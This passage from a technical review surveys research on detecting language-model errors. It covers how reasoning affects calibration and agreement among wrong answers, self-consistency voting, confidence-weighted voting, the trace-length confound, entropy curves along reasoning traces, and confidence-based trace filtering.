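Even when step-by-step reasoning lowers AUROC, fewer errors may go unnoticed, because the model makes fewer of them. On the science questions, Llama's error rate fell from 9.5% to 2.3% with reasoning. Without reasoning, a detector would have to catch three-quarters of the errors to leave as few undetected as reasoning does with no detector.

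Cheng and colleagues then tested eight detectors on three sets of factual questions and one set of news summaries, using four models, three styles of reasoning prompt and two ways of judging answers. Hallucinations mostly became rarer with the reasoning prompts. Llama's accuracy rose from 49% to 65% on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, but hardly changed on trivia. AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 comparisons (57%). We would expect it to fall in about half if the prompts made no difference to detection.

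AUROC fell more often for some detectors than for others. Out of 96 comparisons for each detector, it fell in 64 for perplexity and in 68 for a version of SelfCheckGPT that asks a model whether other samples support the response. It fell in 56 for the version that looks for contradictions between samples and in 48 for EigenScore, which compares the samples' hidden states. These counts don't measure how much AUROC fell.

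One example shows why comparing samples can still work. A model wrongly answered a question about the actor Walter Matthau's first film. After a reasoning prompt, it gave the same kind of wrong answer but referred to "reliable sources", and its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling still produced the right answer, *The Kentuckian*, in 3 of 15 samples for one detector and 1 of 20 for another.

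### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models work step by step without being prompted to. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four from late 2024 and early 2025, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their token probabilities were not available, so the researchers asked the models for confidence percentages instead. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers.

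Mei and colleagues also varied how much two of the models reasoned. On graduate-level science questions, more reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy barely rose and calibration error grew, because the models became more confident in their wrong answers. The results probably differ because a model can work out a physics problem but not an obscure date it never learned. Mei and colleagues suggest that the token probabilities concentrate on the most likely path, but they could not measure this.

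These results are compatible with Podolak and Verma's finding that reasoning made stated confidence better at detecting errors, because an overconfident model can still state higher confidence for its right answers than for its wrong ones.

Whether reasoning models also hallucinate more depends on how developers train them, according to Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* They compared reasoning models with the models that developers had started from, or the closest available ones. Like Nakkiran and colleagues, they measured confidence by the share of the most common answer, here among ten samples. These are some of their results on trivia questions:

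| Reasoning training | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on traces, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 68.1% → 70.8% | 0.146 → 0.120 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DeepMath-Zero | 54.5% → 34.4% | 0.114 → 0.156 |
| Fine-tuning on traces only | R1-distilled Qwen-14B | 64.3% → 58.6% | 0.112 → 0.127 |
| Fine-tuning on traces only | Qwen3-14B | 60.6% → 62.3% | 0.110 → 0.183 |

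All four models with both stages of training became more accurate on trivia and on SimpleQA, while models with only one stage usually became less accurate on at least one of the two. Some of the lost accuracy is unrelated to made-up facts. In about 15% to 18% of its wrong outputs, DeepMath-Zero kept repeating the same flawed line of thought, in one case without ever giving an answer. The models also differ in their training data and developers, so the order of training stages may not explain the differences in accuracy. Only Qwen3-32B was compared with and without reasoning on the same weights, and reasoning raised its accuracy on trivia from 61.1% to 65.1%.

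### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Qwen3 models have a setting that turns the long reasoning trace on or off. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) uses this setting to study whether reasoning makes wrong answers agree with each other. Because the weights stay the same, differences in size or training cannot explain the results.

Althoubi tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with step-by-step reasoning on and off, along with two Olmo 3 reasoning models and two Gemma 3 models without reasoning training. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times at temperature 0.6, and the Qwen3 models did this in both modes. This produced 74,944 responses, half of them from Qwen3. The problems came from five benchmarks. MATH-500, AIME and AMC have open-ended maths problems. GPQA-Diamond has multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science with four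 options, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects with ten options.

Qwen3 wrote about 1,400 tokens per problem even with reasoning switched off, and 6,300 with it on. The experiment therefore mostly compares short reasoning with long reasoning, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared reasoning with direct answers.

Althoubi's main measure is the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples for a problem are the same:

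C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give a particular wrong answer a. Suppose eight samples contain two right answers and six wrong ones. If the wrong answers split 4, 1, 1, the index is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.40. If they split 2, 2, 1, 1, it is (2 × 1 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5) ≈ 0.13. A higher index generally goes with lower entropy among the wrong answers, here 0.87 for the 4, 1, 1 split and 1.33 for the 2, 2, 1, 1 split.

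How the wrong answers split also affects self-consistency, which picks the answer with the most votes. If the six wrong answers split 4, 1, 1, the most common one beats the right answer by four votes to two, but if they split 2, 2, 1, 1, the right answer ties for first place.

These are the results for Qwen3 with reasoning off and then on. A problem counts as mostly wrong if fewer than half of its samples are right:

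| Benchmark | Model size | Collision index | Problems mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.38 → 0.51 | 11% → 3% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.30 → 0.49 | 12% → 3% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.14 → 0.26 | 80% → 17% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.10 → 0.19 | 79% → 14% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.22 → 0.25 | 31% → 6% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.16 → 0.59 | 31% → 5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8B | 0.65 → 0.77 | 47% → 34% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32B | 0.61 → 0.74 | 39% → 27% |
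| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.60 → 0.75 | 21% → 15% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.59 → 0.77 | 19% → 11% |

The collision index rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. If switching on reasoning had no effect, the chance of ten rises out of ten would be 1 in 1,024, but this figure overstates the evidence because the comparisons involve only two sets of weights. Six of the ten rises were statistically significant individually.

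Reasoning also changes which problems a model gets wrong. Qwen3-8B made at least two errors on 117 of the MATH-500 problems with reasoning off and on only 25 with it on, and those 25 are probably harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which the model made at least two errors in each mode. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.12, so the difference in problems does not explain the result.

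Althoubi also found that reasoning cut the number of different answers on the maths benchmarks to 43–65% of the number without reasoning. This is weaker evidence, since a model that is right more often gives fewer different answers anyway.

The experiment does not show why wrong answers agree more. Perhaps longer reasoning corrects careless slips, which could lead to almost any number, so more of the remaining errors come from misunderstanding the problem in the same way each time.

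The study has one author, and its models have at most 32 billion parameters. In its favour, Althoubi predicted in writing that the reasoning models would have a collision index above 0.45 on MATH-500 and that the others would be below it. The prediction was correct for all eight models.

Stronger models also repeat their errors. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) cites a test by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 90% of financial questions correctly. When Zhang and colleagues reworded the questions without changing their meaning, 60% of the errors had a consistency of at least 0.8. The test did not switch reasoning on and off, so it does not show whether reasoning causes the agreement.

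### Effects on voting

Self-consistency should help reasoning models less if reasoning makes wrong answers agree, but on average it removed at least as large a share of errors with reasoning as without. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 84.4% to 89.4% with reasoning off and from 94.8% to 96.4% with it on. The gain was smaller with reasoning on, but the model also had only about a third as many errors to fix. Voting removed 31% of those errors, compared with 32% with reasoning off. Across all eight models, the average was 25% with and without reasoning. On the other four benchmarks, voting removed 16% of the errors for reasoning models and 9% for the others.

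The harm is hard to see because voting is likely to fail only when most samples are wrong, and reasoning reduced the average share of such problems from 37% to 14% (last column of the table). This share includes problems on which all eight samples were wrong, which voting cannot fix whether or not the wrong answers agree.

When one to three of a problem's eight samples were right, voting by Qwen3-8B found the right answer 13% of the time with reasoning off and 7% with it on. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 20% and 15%. The collision index predicts this kind of harm, but there were too few of these problems to rule out chance. The two effects roughly cancel out in overall accuracy.

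Voting can make a model less accurate on most problems and still raise its average accuracy. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.3 and one wrong answer has 0.5. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote over 64 samples is nearly always wrong. If the two probabilities are swapped, voting raises accuracy from 50% to over 95%.

Bahuguna measured how voting affects accuracy on all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, with 64 samples per question from two small models that had no special reasoning training. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions but raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%. For Llama-3-8B, it lowered accuracy on 65.7% but raised the average from 27.3% to 31.3%. The 56.6% and 65.7% include questions where accuracy fell only slightly. On the worst question, Qwen's accuracy fell by 47 points.

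Agreement among a model's samples was a poor guide to whether voting would give the right answer. When at least three-quarters of Qwen's samples agreed on a question, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama, the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than on questions where its samples agreed less. Llama's results are less surprising because it did barely better than random guessing on this benchmark.

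Bahuguna found no explanation for why agreement between samples fails as a warning sign. Althoubi proposes that reasoning concentrates the errors. This could explain at most part of the failure, because Bahuguna's models wrote fairly short chains of thought and their samples still agreed on wrong answers.

### Weighting votes by confidence

A natural remedy is to give more weight to samples with higher confidence. If three samples give the answer 12 with a confidence of 0.5 each and two give 15 with 0.9 each, 12 wins the plain vote by three to two, but 15 wins the weighted vote by 1.8 to 1.5.

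Althoubi tested seven versions of this, using signals such as token entropy, log-probability and trace length, with eight models on five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat plain voting by a statistically significant margin after a correction for the number of tests. Before the correction, only five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

Weighted voting chose the same answer as plain voting 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, so weighting may help slightly. Althoubi did not test methods that discard low-confidence samples before voting, and confidence might matter more with a larger number of samples.

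Bahuguna's measurements suggest why confidence helps so little here. He compared the log-probability of the option letter Qwen2.5-7B chose with that of the next most likely letter. Even when a sample disagreed with the most common answer, the median difference was at least 20.4 nats, or odds of more than 700 million to one, apparently because the chain of thought had already determined the answer.

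The difference in log-probability carried some information about whether a sample was right when he compared samples from different questions. It was above 10 nats for 82% of right samples and 76% of wrong ones. He found no clear difference between right and wrong samples for the same question. A voting method has to choose between answers to the same question, so a signal that only separates easy questions from hard ones does not help it.

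### Entropy at the answer and entropy across answers

Averaging token entropy over the whole response does not avoid this problem, because the answer token has little effect on the average. In a sample of Bahuguna's responses, the answer was only one of about 600 tokens, and average token entropy was 0.2232 nats with it included and 0.2237 without it. The average at the answer token was 0.05 nats. Whether a response crosses a threshold on average entropy therefore depends mostly on how predictable its prose is.

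Althoubi compared how well token entropy at the answer and entropy over the eight sampled answers detect errors. Averaged over the five benchmarks, answer-token entropy had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.62 for the eight models. Results for a single model also varied widely across benchmarks. For Olmo-3-Think-32B, the AUROC was 0.39 on MATH-500, which is worse than chance, and 0.80 on AIME. Entropy over sampled answers had average AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.88, and its AUROC was at least 0.60 for every model on every benchmark.

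Agreement between samples still became a somewhat weaker warning sign with reasoning on. On MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.92 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.96 to 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. On MMLU-Pro, it fell from 0.85 to 0.72 for the 8B model and from 0.87 to 0.77 for the 32B model. On GPQA-Diamond, it hardly changed.

Multiple-choice questions also limit how well any detector can do, because a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. Althoubi calculates this limit for a model that either knows the answer or guesses at random. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is c, it knows a fraction K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the answers, and the highest possible AUROC is

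K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a.

The first term is the share of right answers that the model knew, which a perfect detector would rank above all errors. The second is half the share that were lucky guesses, which the detector could separate from errors no better than chance. Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of the four-option GPQA questions that it answered with a valid option. This gives K = 0.18 and a limit of 0.735, so its AUROC of 0.605 for agreement is closer to the best possible score than it looks. The limit does not explain the fall on MMLU-Pro, because the limit there was at least 0.98 for both Qwen3 models in both modes.

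For Qwen3-8B, switching on reasoning seemed to reverse the relationship between confidence at the answer token and correctness. Althoubi fitted a linear formula that predicted correctness from six signals, including agreement and trace length. The weight on the answer's log-probability was +0.13 with reasoning off and −0.18 with it on. So with reasoning on, higher confidence predicted an error when the other five signals were held fixed, though confidence on its own might still rank right answers above wrong ones. Althoubi gives no margin of error for these weights, and for Qwen3-32B the weight was negative in both modes (−0.08 with reasoning off and −0.38 with it on).

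Combining the six signals hardly improved on agreement alone. The combined formula, fitted on MATH-500, raised the average AUROC by 0.012 across all five benchmarks, but did not raise it across the four that were not used to fit it.

### Trace length as a hidden cause

Hard problems tend to produce longer reasoning traces and more errors. Any score that changes with length can therefore appear to detect errors, even if it carries no information beyond length. *U-Space* (2026) compared trace lengths on four benchmarks. The median wrong trace was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one, although the lengths of right and wrong traces overlapped a lot.

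Averaging a score over tokens does not remove the effect of length. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured how scores from Llama 3.1 8B changed as its outputs got longer. The total surprisal of an output rose, as expected, but perplexity and average token entropy fell. These trends were misleading in translation, where length had almost no relation to quality, but in grade-school maths longer answers were less accurate, so length helped to predict errors.

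The correction fits a straight line relating score to response length, then subtracts the typical score for that length from each response's score. Suppose average token entropy is typically 0.40 for 100-token responses and 0.30 for 300-token responses. A 100-token response with an entropy of 0.38 is then 0.02 below what is typical for its length, while a 300-token response with an entropy of 0.35 is 0.05 above. After the correction, the longer response looks more suspect, although its raw entropy is lower. For maths and summaries, where length is related to quality, the method also adds an adjustment to keep the part of the link between length and score that reflects quality.

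Length can also affect the grader. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Golinski and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a grader and an uncertainty score share any bias, the AUROC is systematically wrong, and more data will not fix it. Suppose a model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, and 40 of each are correct. Length then doesn't predict errors, so its AUROC is 0.5. But if the grader marks 20 of the correct long answers as wrong, the AUROC for length rises to 0.71, because length predicts the grader's mistakes.

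The grading method may have affected Cheng and colleagues' results, since reasoning prompts can also make answers wordier. On one dataset, a reasoning prompt raised Llama's accuracy from 40% to 77% when they judged answers by meaning, but only from 30% to 37% when they compared the text. Althoubi avoided most of this problem by grading only the final number or option letter.

Some researchers use the length of the reasoning trace as a warning sign. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested six reasoning models built from Qwen2.5 on ten datasets, mostly of factual and multiple-choice questions. For OpenThinker2-32B, trace length had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.74 for the probability of the whole output, which requires access to token probabilities. Length was a much weaker signal in the models without reasoning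 training, with an average of 0.56 for Qwen2.5-7B. Devic and colleagues conclude that reasoning training is what makes trace length a useful signal.

On MATH-500, however, Althoubi found that length worked equally well with and without reasoning training. Its AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.93 across all eight models and was highest for Gemma-3-27B, which has no reasoning training. On multiple-choice questions, the range was 0.52 to 0.80. Althoubi attributes the difference to length varying more with difficulty in open-ended maths. The two findings can both be right, each for its own kind of question.

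Counting words of doubt may add little to measuring a trace's length, because longer traces contain more of these words. Devic and colleagues counted occurrences of the 50 kinds of token with the highest average entropy, including "maybe" and "perhaps", and got an average AUROC of 0.74 for OpenThinker2-32B. In the reasoning models, this count was closely correlated with trace length, with a median correlation above 0.8. Althoubi counted hedging expressions in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500 and got an AUROC of 0.81, but this fell to 0.47, slightly below chance, after removing the effect of length.

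The fall to 0.47 shows that, in this model and on this benchmark, the hedge count added no information beyond length. Hedging may still be useful to someone who has no other signal.

The length of a reasoning trace also seems to reflect more than how hard a question is for models in general. When Devic and colleagues grouped 10,000 maths questions by difficulty, as rated by GPT-4o, longer traces still predicted errors within each group. But a question that GPT-4o rates as easy can be hard for another model, so difficulty may still vary within the groups.

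*SELFDOUBT*, another method for reasoning models, measures uncertainty by the ratio of hedges to explicit self-checks. A model that writes "maybe" and then verifies the result gets a lower uncertainty score than one that leaves the doubt unresolved. Both hedges and self-checks can become more frequent in longer traces, so their ratio may depend less on length than a simple count of hedges.

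## Does entropy along a reasoning trace show that the reasoning is going wrong?

A reasoning trace can go wrong at a single step, and averaging entropy over thousands of tokens will hide that step. Some researchers therefore plot entropy along the trace and look for signs of error. These curves help predict whether the final answer will be wrong, but there is much less evidence that they can show which step is at fault.

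### Two curves with similar names

Researchers use "entropy trajectory" for two things. A token-entropy curve shows how uncertain the model is about the next token at each position. An answer-entropy curve shows how varied the final answers would be if the model continued from each point many times.

The token-entropy curve takes almost no extra computation because the model already computes next-token probabilities, but plotting it requires access to those probabilities. Entropy can be near zero in the middle of a word and high at the start of the next sentence. This makes the raw curve very jagged, so researchers usually smooth it.

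Answer-entropy curves are calculated by sampling continuations from points along the trace, as Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues did to measure alignment. This method needs only text, but a lot of it. In *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Zhao (2026) sampled five short continuations after each step and estimates that this uses about 1,500 tokens per problem in total, while the solutions themselves averaged 235 tokens.

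Token entropy can be high when the entropy over final answers is low, and vice versa. If a model has already reached the answer 12 and then writes "Alternatively" to try another method, token entropy may jump even though every continuation still ends in 12. When a question can be read in two ways, the model may copy out the given numbers with almost no token entropy while its continuations split evenly between two answers.

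### Token entropy in right and wrong traces

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, report that token entropy drops more often and further in correct traces than in wrong ones. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, found that it falls at similar rates in both. The two teams used the same 30 competition problems, so the explanation probably lies in the models or in how they drew the curves:

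| | Jiang and colleagues | Kim, Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024 |
| Models | Reasoning models | Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-14B-Base, which are not reasoning models |
| Curve | Average entropy of all tokens so far, with every trace rescaled to 501 points | Token entropy by reasoning step |
| Averaging | 16 random samples of traces, pooled across problems | Not described |
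| Entropy in correct traces | Falls more sharply | Falls about as fast as in wrong traces |

Reasoning training is the most likely explanation. *Think Just Enough* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared average token entropy in right and wrong answers to the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. For three models with advanced post-training, right answers had clearly lower entropy. If the values follow a bell curve, the reported gaps correspond to an AUROC of about 0.70. For Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, right answers averaged 0.242 bits and wrong ones 0.255. That difference was not statistically significant and corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55. As Llama refined its answers, entropy fell in parallel for right and wrong ones, much as in Kim, Luo and colleagues' curves. Llama also differs from the other models in size, developer and training data, so this comparison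 does not isolate the effect of reasoning training.

How each kind of model fails may also matter. Kim, Luo and colleagues found that 50% to 83% of wrong answers from models without reasoning training, depending on the model and dataset, involved some form of collapse, such as looping or drifting to another problem. One model was still restating the same algebraic identity at step 245. Repeated text is easy to predict, so its token entropy is probably low. A stuck reasoning model is more likely to keep writing "wait" and "maybe", which tend to be high-entropy tokens.

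Pooling traces across problems could exaggerate the difference that Jiang and colleagues found. Suppose entropy falls steeply in every trace on an easy problem and stays flat in every trace on a hard one. If the model is right in 14 of 16 attempts at the easy problem and 2 of 16 at the hard one, then entropy falls steeply in 14 of the 16 correct traces but only 2 of the 16 wrong ones. The pooled curves for correct and wrong traces would look very different, even though the curve cannot separate right from wrong attempts at either problem. Jiang and colleagues also show a right and a wrong trace for the same problem, and entropy does fall more in the right one, but this is a single pair. Neither team gives an AUROC for individual traces.

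### Rewarding drops in token entropy

Jiang and colleagues turned their observation into a training reward. They did not want to penalise high entropy itself, because forking tokens, where the reasoning could take different directions, have high entropy too. Their score instead adds up every drop from one token to the next, ignoring the first 0.01 nats of each, and divides by the logarithm of the trace length:

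score = Σ max(Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ − 0.01, 0) / log(T + 1),

where Hₜ is the entropy at token t and T is the number of tokens in the trace. Suppose a five-token trace has entropies of 0.1, 1.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. The drops are 1.0 and 0.8, so the score is 1.78/log 6 ≈ 0.99.

Entropy in this example ends where it began. In any trace, the sum of the drops equals the sum of the rises plus the first entropy minus the last. Over thousands of tokens that difference is negligible, so a high score means that entropy goes up and down a lot, not that it declines overall. The paper's smoothed curves show a different property, a decline in average entropy.

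The same arithmetic weakens one of the paper's checks for reward gaming. Jiang and colleagues reasoned that a model exploiting the reward would raise its entropy just to lower it again, which would increase the ratio of rises to drops. The ratio stayed near 1, but it would have done so regardless. They also counted how often entropy changed direction, which fell from about 1,013 times per trace to 610 on grade-school maths. Responses got shorter in nearly the same proportion, from 2,281 tokens to 1,324.

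The reward seemed to help. After a further stage of training that favoured short responses, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 66.1% on five benchmarks across four runs, and 68.4% in the best run. Ordinary GRPO reached 64.2%. The reward applies only to traces with a correct final answer, and Jiang and colleagues state that a drop in entropy does not show that an intermediate step is correct.

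Kim, Luo and colleagues explain that token entropy could miss a faulty step altogether because it measures uncertainty about the next token rather than about the answer. If a trace uses a diameter as the radius, the area calculation that follows can still have low entropy. They call this "silent divergence", in which each line follows from the one before without contradiction, but the trace moves steadily away from the right answer.

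### The shape of the answer-entropy curve

An answer-entropy curve avoids part of this problem because it measures uncertainty about the answer directly. Zhao had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write one solution to each problem at temperature 0.1, then cut each solution at its "Step 1", "Step 2" labels, or at line breaks and sentence ends if there were no labels. From each cut, the model wrote five continuations of up to 150 tokens each at temperature 0.7, and Zhao took the last number in each continuation as the answer.

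Zhao then compared two summaries of the curve. One is the total fall, which is the entropy at the first cut minus the entropy at the last. The other is whether the curve is what Zhao calls monotone, meaning that no step raises entropy by more than 0.01 nats.

Here is an invented example. A baker fills four trays with 12 rolls each, six rolls burn, and the rest sell for $2 each. The baker earns (48 − 6) × 2 = $84. Two five-step traces give these answers when the model continues from each cut:

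| Cut after | Trace A: answers | Entropy | Trace B: answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 84, 84, 96, 90, 42 | 1.33 | 84, 84, 96, 90, 42 | 1.33 |
| Step 2 | 84, 84, 96, 96, 90 | 1.05 | 96, 96, 96, 96, 84 | 0.50 |
| Step 3 | 84, 84, 84, 96, 96 | 0.67 | 96, 96, 90, 90, 84 | 1.05 |
| Step 4 | 84, 84, 84, 84, 96 | 0.50 | 90, 90, 90, 96, 96 | 0.67 |
| Step 5 | 84, 84, 84, 84, 84 | 0 | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 0 |

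Entropy falls by a total of 1.33 in both traces, but only trace A is monotone. In trace B, step 2 multiplies 48 rolls by $2, and most continuations stop at $96. Step 3 brings in the burnt rolls, which puts that answer in doubt, and entropy rises. Entropy then falls at step 4, the faulty step, which subtracts six dollars instead of six rolls.

In a pilot with 300 problems from GSM8K, the grade-school maths dataset, the total fall did not predict whether the answer was right. Its rank correlation with correctness was −0.06, where 0 means no relationship and ±1 a perfect one. On easy problems the continuations may agree from the start, so entropy has little room to fall. On hard ones it can fall a long way to a wrong answer. In the pilot it fell by 0.68 on average for wrong answers and 0.59 for right ones. Rises in entropy did predict errors, in the pilot and in larger tests:

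| Number of rises | GSM8K, 1,319 problems | MATH-500, 500 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2% correct | 63.7% correct |
| 1 | 86.4% | 43.4% |
| 2 | 72.3% | 24.2% |
| 3 or more | 63.9% | 9.7% |

On GSM8K, 68% of the curves were monotone, compared with 27% on the harder MATH-500 problems. Zhao also tested Mistral-7B on 300 GSM8K problems and found a larger gap in accuracy, with 72.3% of monotone traces correct and 37.6% of the others.

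The finding that total fall doesn't matter is less secure than the finding that shape does, because the −0.06 comes only from the pilot. Qwen got 63.0% of the pilot problems right but about 89.5% of the full dataset, even though the pilot problems were randomly sampled from it. Chance can't explain a difference that large, so something else must have changed between the runs. The accuracy gap between monotone and other traces was 21.9 percentage points in the pilot, but only 5 to 14 points when the pilot was repeated with three other random seeds, and overall accuracy was higher in those repeats.

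Some of the rises are probably sampling noise. Suppose that at every cut the model would answer 84 in 80% of continuations and 96 in the other 20%. With five samples per cut, the measured entropy would rise at about a third of the steps, even though the true entropy never changes. A trace whose continuations always agree would never show a rise. The number of rises may therefore partly measure how long the model stays undecided. This would also help explain why, among traces with at least one rise, the size of the largest rise did not help predict correctness.

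Entropy has more chances to rise in a longer trace, and longer traces tend to be wrong more often for other reasons. The relationship still held after Zhao corrected for the number of steps. Zhao also grouped problems by how well three complete attempts agreed, a rough measure of difficulty, and found gaps of 18 to 24 points within each group.

Agreement between answers is a strong alternative to the entropy curve as a practical warning. If the system answers only the 221 pilot problems with monotone curves, 68.8% of its answers are right. Choosing the same number of problems by agreement among three complete solutions gives 70.6% and uses about 830 tokens per problem instead of 1,500.

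Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues assume that falls in answer entropy bring the right answer closer on average (the Stepwise Informativeness Assumption). If so, we would expect some link between the entropy curve and correctness. Zhao's results support a link only with the correctness of the final answer. Zhao had no labels for individual steps, so the study cannot show whether rises in entropy coincide with mistakes. In the pilot, 31% of the monotone traces ended in a wrong answer, and 47% of the traces with a rise ended in the right one.

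### Stopping when entropy is low

Sharma and Chopra use token entropy to decide whether a model should keep thinking. The model makes a first pass of up to 8,192 tokens, and the software computes the entropy at each position from the 20 most likely tokens, then averages it over the pass. If the average is below a threshold, the model stops and gives its answer. Otherwise, it refines the answer in up to three more passes. The simplest threshold is the average entropy of correct answers on a few example problems.

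They report savings of 25% to 50% with no loss of accuracy in most tests. Qwen3-30B answered 57% of GPQA-Diamond questions correctly after the first pass and 70.7% after all four. It answered correctly on 92% of the questions that fell below the threshold.

However, by the paper's definition, that 92% counts answers after all four passes, so it shows that low entropy identifies questions the model will eventually get right, not that the first answer was already right. The token savings may also be smaller than reported. In the main results, every savings figure for AIME matches a whole number of the 30 problems (36.7% is 11 of 30, for instance), which suggests that the percentages count questions stopped early, not tokens saved. If all four passes were equally long, stopping 11 of 30 questions after one pass would save 27.5% of the tokens. For Qwen3-30B on AIME 2024, the main results give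 a saving of 43.3%, but a later comparison of thresholds gives only 24% for the same kind of threshold.

This method produces one number for a whole pass, so it cannot identify a faulty step. It also stops early when the model is confidently wrong, so a later pass has no chance to correct the mistake.

### Discarding traces with a weak stretch

Althoubi found that weighting votes by confidence hardly changed the outcome, but did not test discarding traces before the vote. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Think with Confidence*. They measured confidence at each token as the average surprisal of the k most likely tokens. This measure rises as entropy falls, because the alternatives have high surprisal when one token has nearly all the probability. For example, confidence is 3.46 for four options with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and 1.39 for four equally likely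 options.

They average this confidence over a sliding window of about 2,000 tokens, so that a weak stretch stands out even in a trace that is confident overall. A trace's score can then be its weakest window, the average of its weakest 10% of windows, or its last 2,048 tokens. They keep only the traces with the highest scores and take a weighted vote among those. These are some of their accuracies with 512 traces per problem:

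| Model | Problems | Plain vote | Weighted by average confidence | Top 10% by confidence at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 72.5% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 85.3% | 85.7% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

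Weighting alone barely changed accuracy, so the gains come from discarding traces. Discarding 90% of them is risky because, if a model makes the same mistake with high confidence in many traces, the filter keeps those and removes low-confidence traces with the right answer. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and offer a version that discards only the least confident 10%, but it usually changed accuracy by one percentage point or less.

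The test set had only 30 problems from HMMT, a student maths competition, so GPT-OSS-120B's loss of 4 percentage points is about one problem and DeepSeek-8B's gain of 14 is about four. Fu and colleagues repeated each test 64 times, sampling new traces for the same problems.

The same score can save computation. After 16 complete traces, the software sets a threshold and then abandons any later trace whose score in the current window falls below it. Together with a rule that stops sampling once the votes agree, this reduced the number of generated tokens by up to 84.7%.

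This method comes closer to locating a fault than the others based on token probabilities, because a low-confidence window is a particular place in the trace. But a window of 2,000 tokens is longer than many complete solutions, and Fu and colleagues tested only whether the vote gave the right answer. They observed that words like "wait" and "think again" often appear where confidence drops, and suggested that such interruptions lead to errors.

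A weak window may contain a needless check or a successful repair rather than the mistake itself. Kim, Luo and colleagues had GPT-5 judge passages where four reasoning models expressed doubt without any visible error. On average, the reasoning had gone wrong in only 24% of these cases. When they stopped two reasoning models from using nine words that express doubt, accuracy fell by around 10%.

Selecting confident traces does not guarantee better reasoning, even when the answer is right. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) graded the most confident traces of nine open models for faithfulness, coherence, usefulness and factual accuracy. Models with similar accuracy differed widely on this measure, and selecting by confidence improved reasoning quality in some cases and lowered it in others.

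### Scoring the trace and the answer together

Several traces can reach the same answer for incompatible reasons. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about where a multinational founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of four answers were New York, which was wrong, and each trace was about a different company. Answer entropy is fairly low here even though the traces contradict each other.

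Their method, RACE, compares one main response with five sampled ones. A small model first shortens each trace to the steps that lead to its answer. RACE then adds up four scores:

- how often steps in the main trace contradict the sampled traces, with more weight on steps that matter to the answer
- the spread of the sampled answers, using SINdex, a variant of semantic entropy
- how poorly the main trace predicts the sampled answers
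- the share of names and other entities in the full trace that are missing from the shortened one, as a sign of speculation

Wang and colleagues base this on a formula for the joint entropy of the trace R and the answer A, given the question Q:

H(R, A | Q) = H(R | Q) + H(A | Q) − I(R; A | Q).

The last term is the mutual information between trace and answer. The formula is correct, but it gives little reason to expect these scores to work. If the trace fully determines the answer, the last two terms cancel and the joint entropy equals the entropy of the trace. This entropy would also be high for a model that knows several valid ways to solve a problem. Counting contradictions is more useful here than measuring entropy, because two valid methods do not contradict each other.

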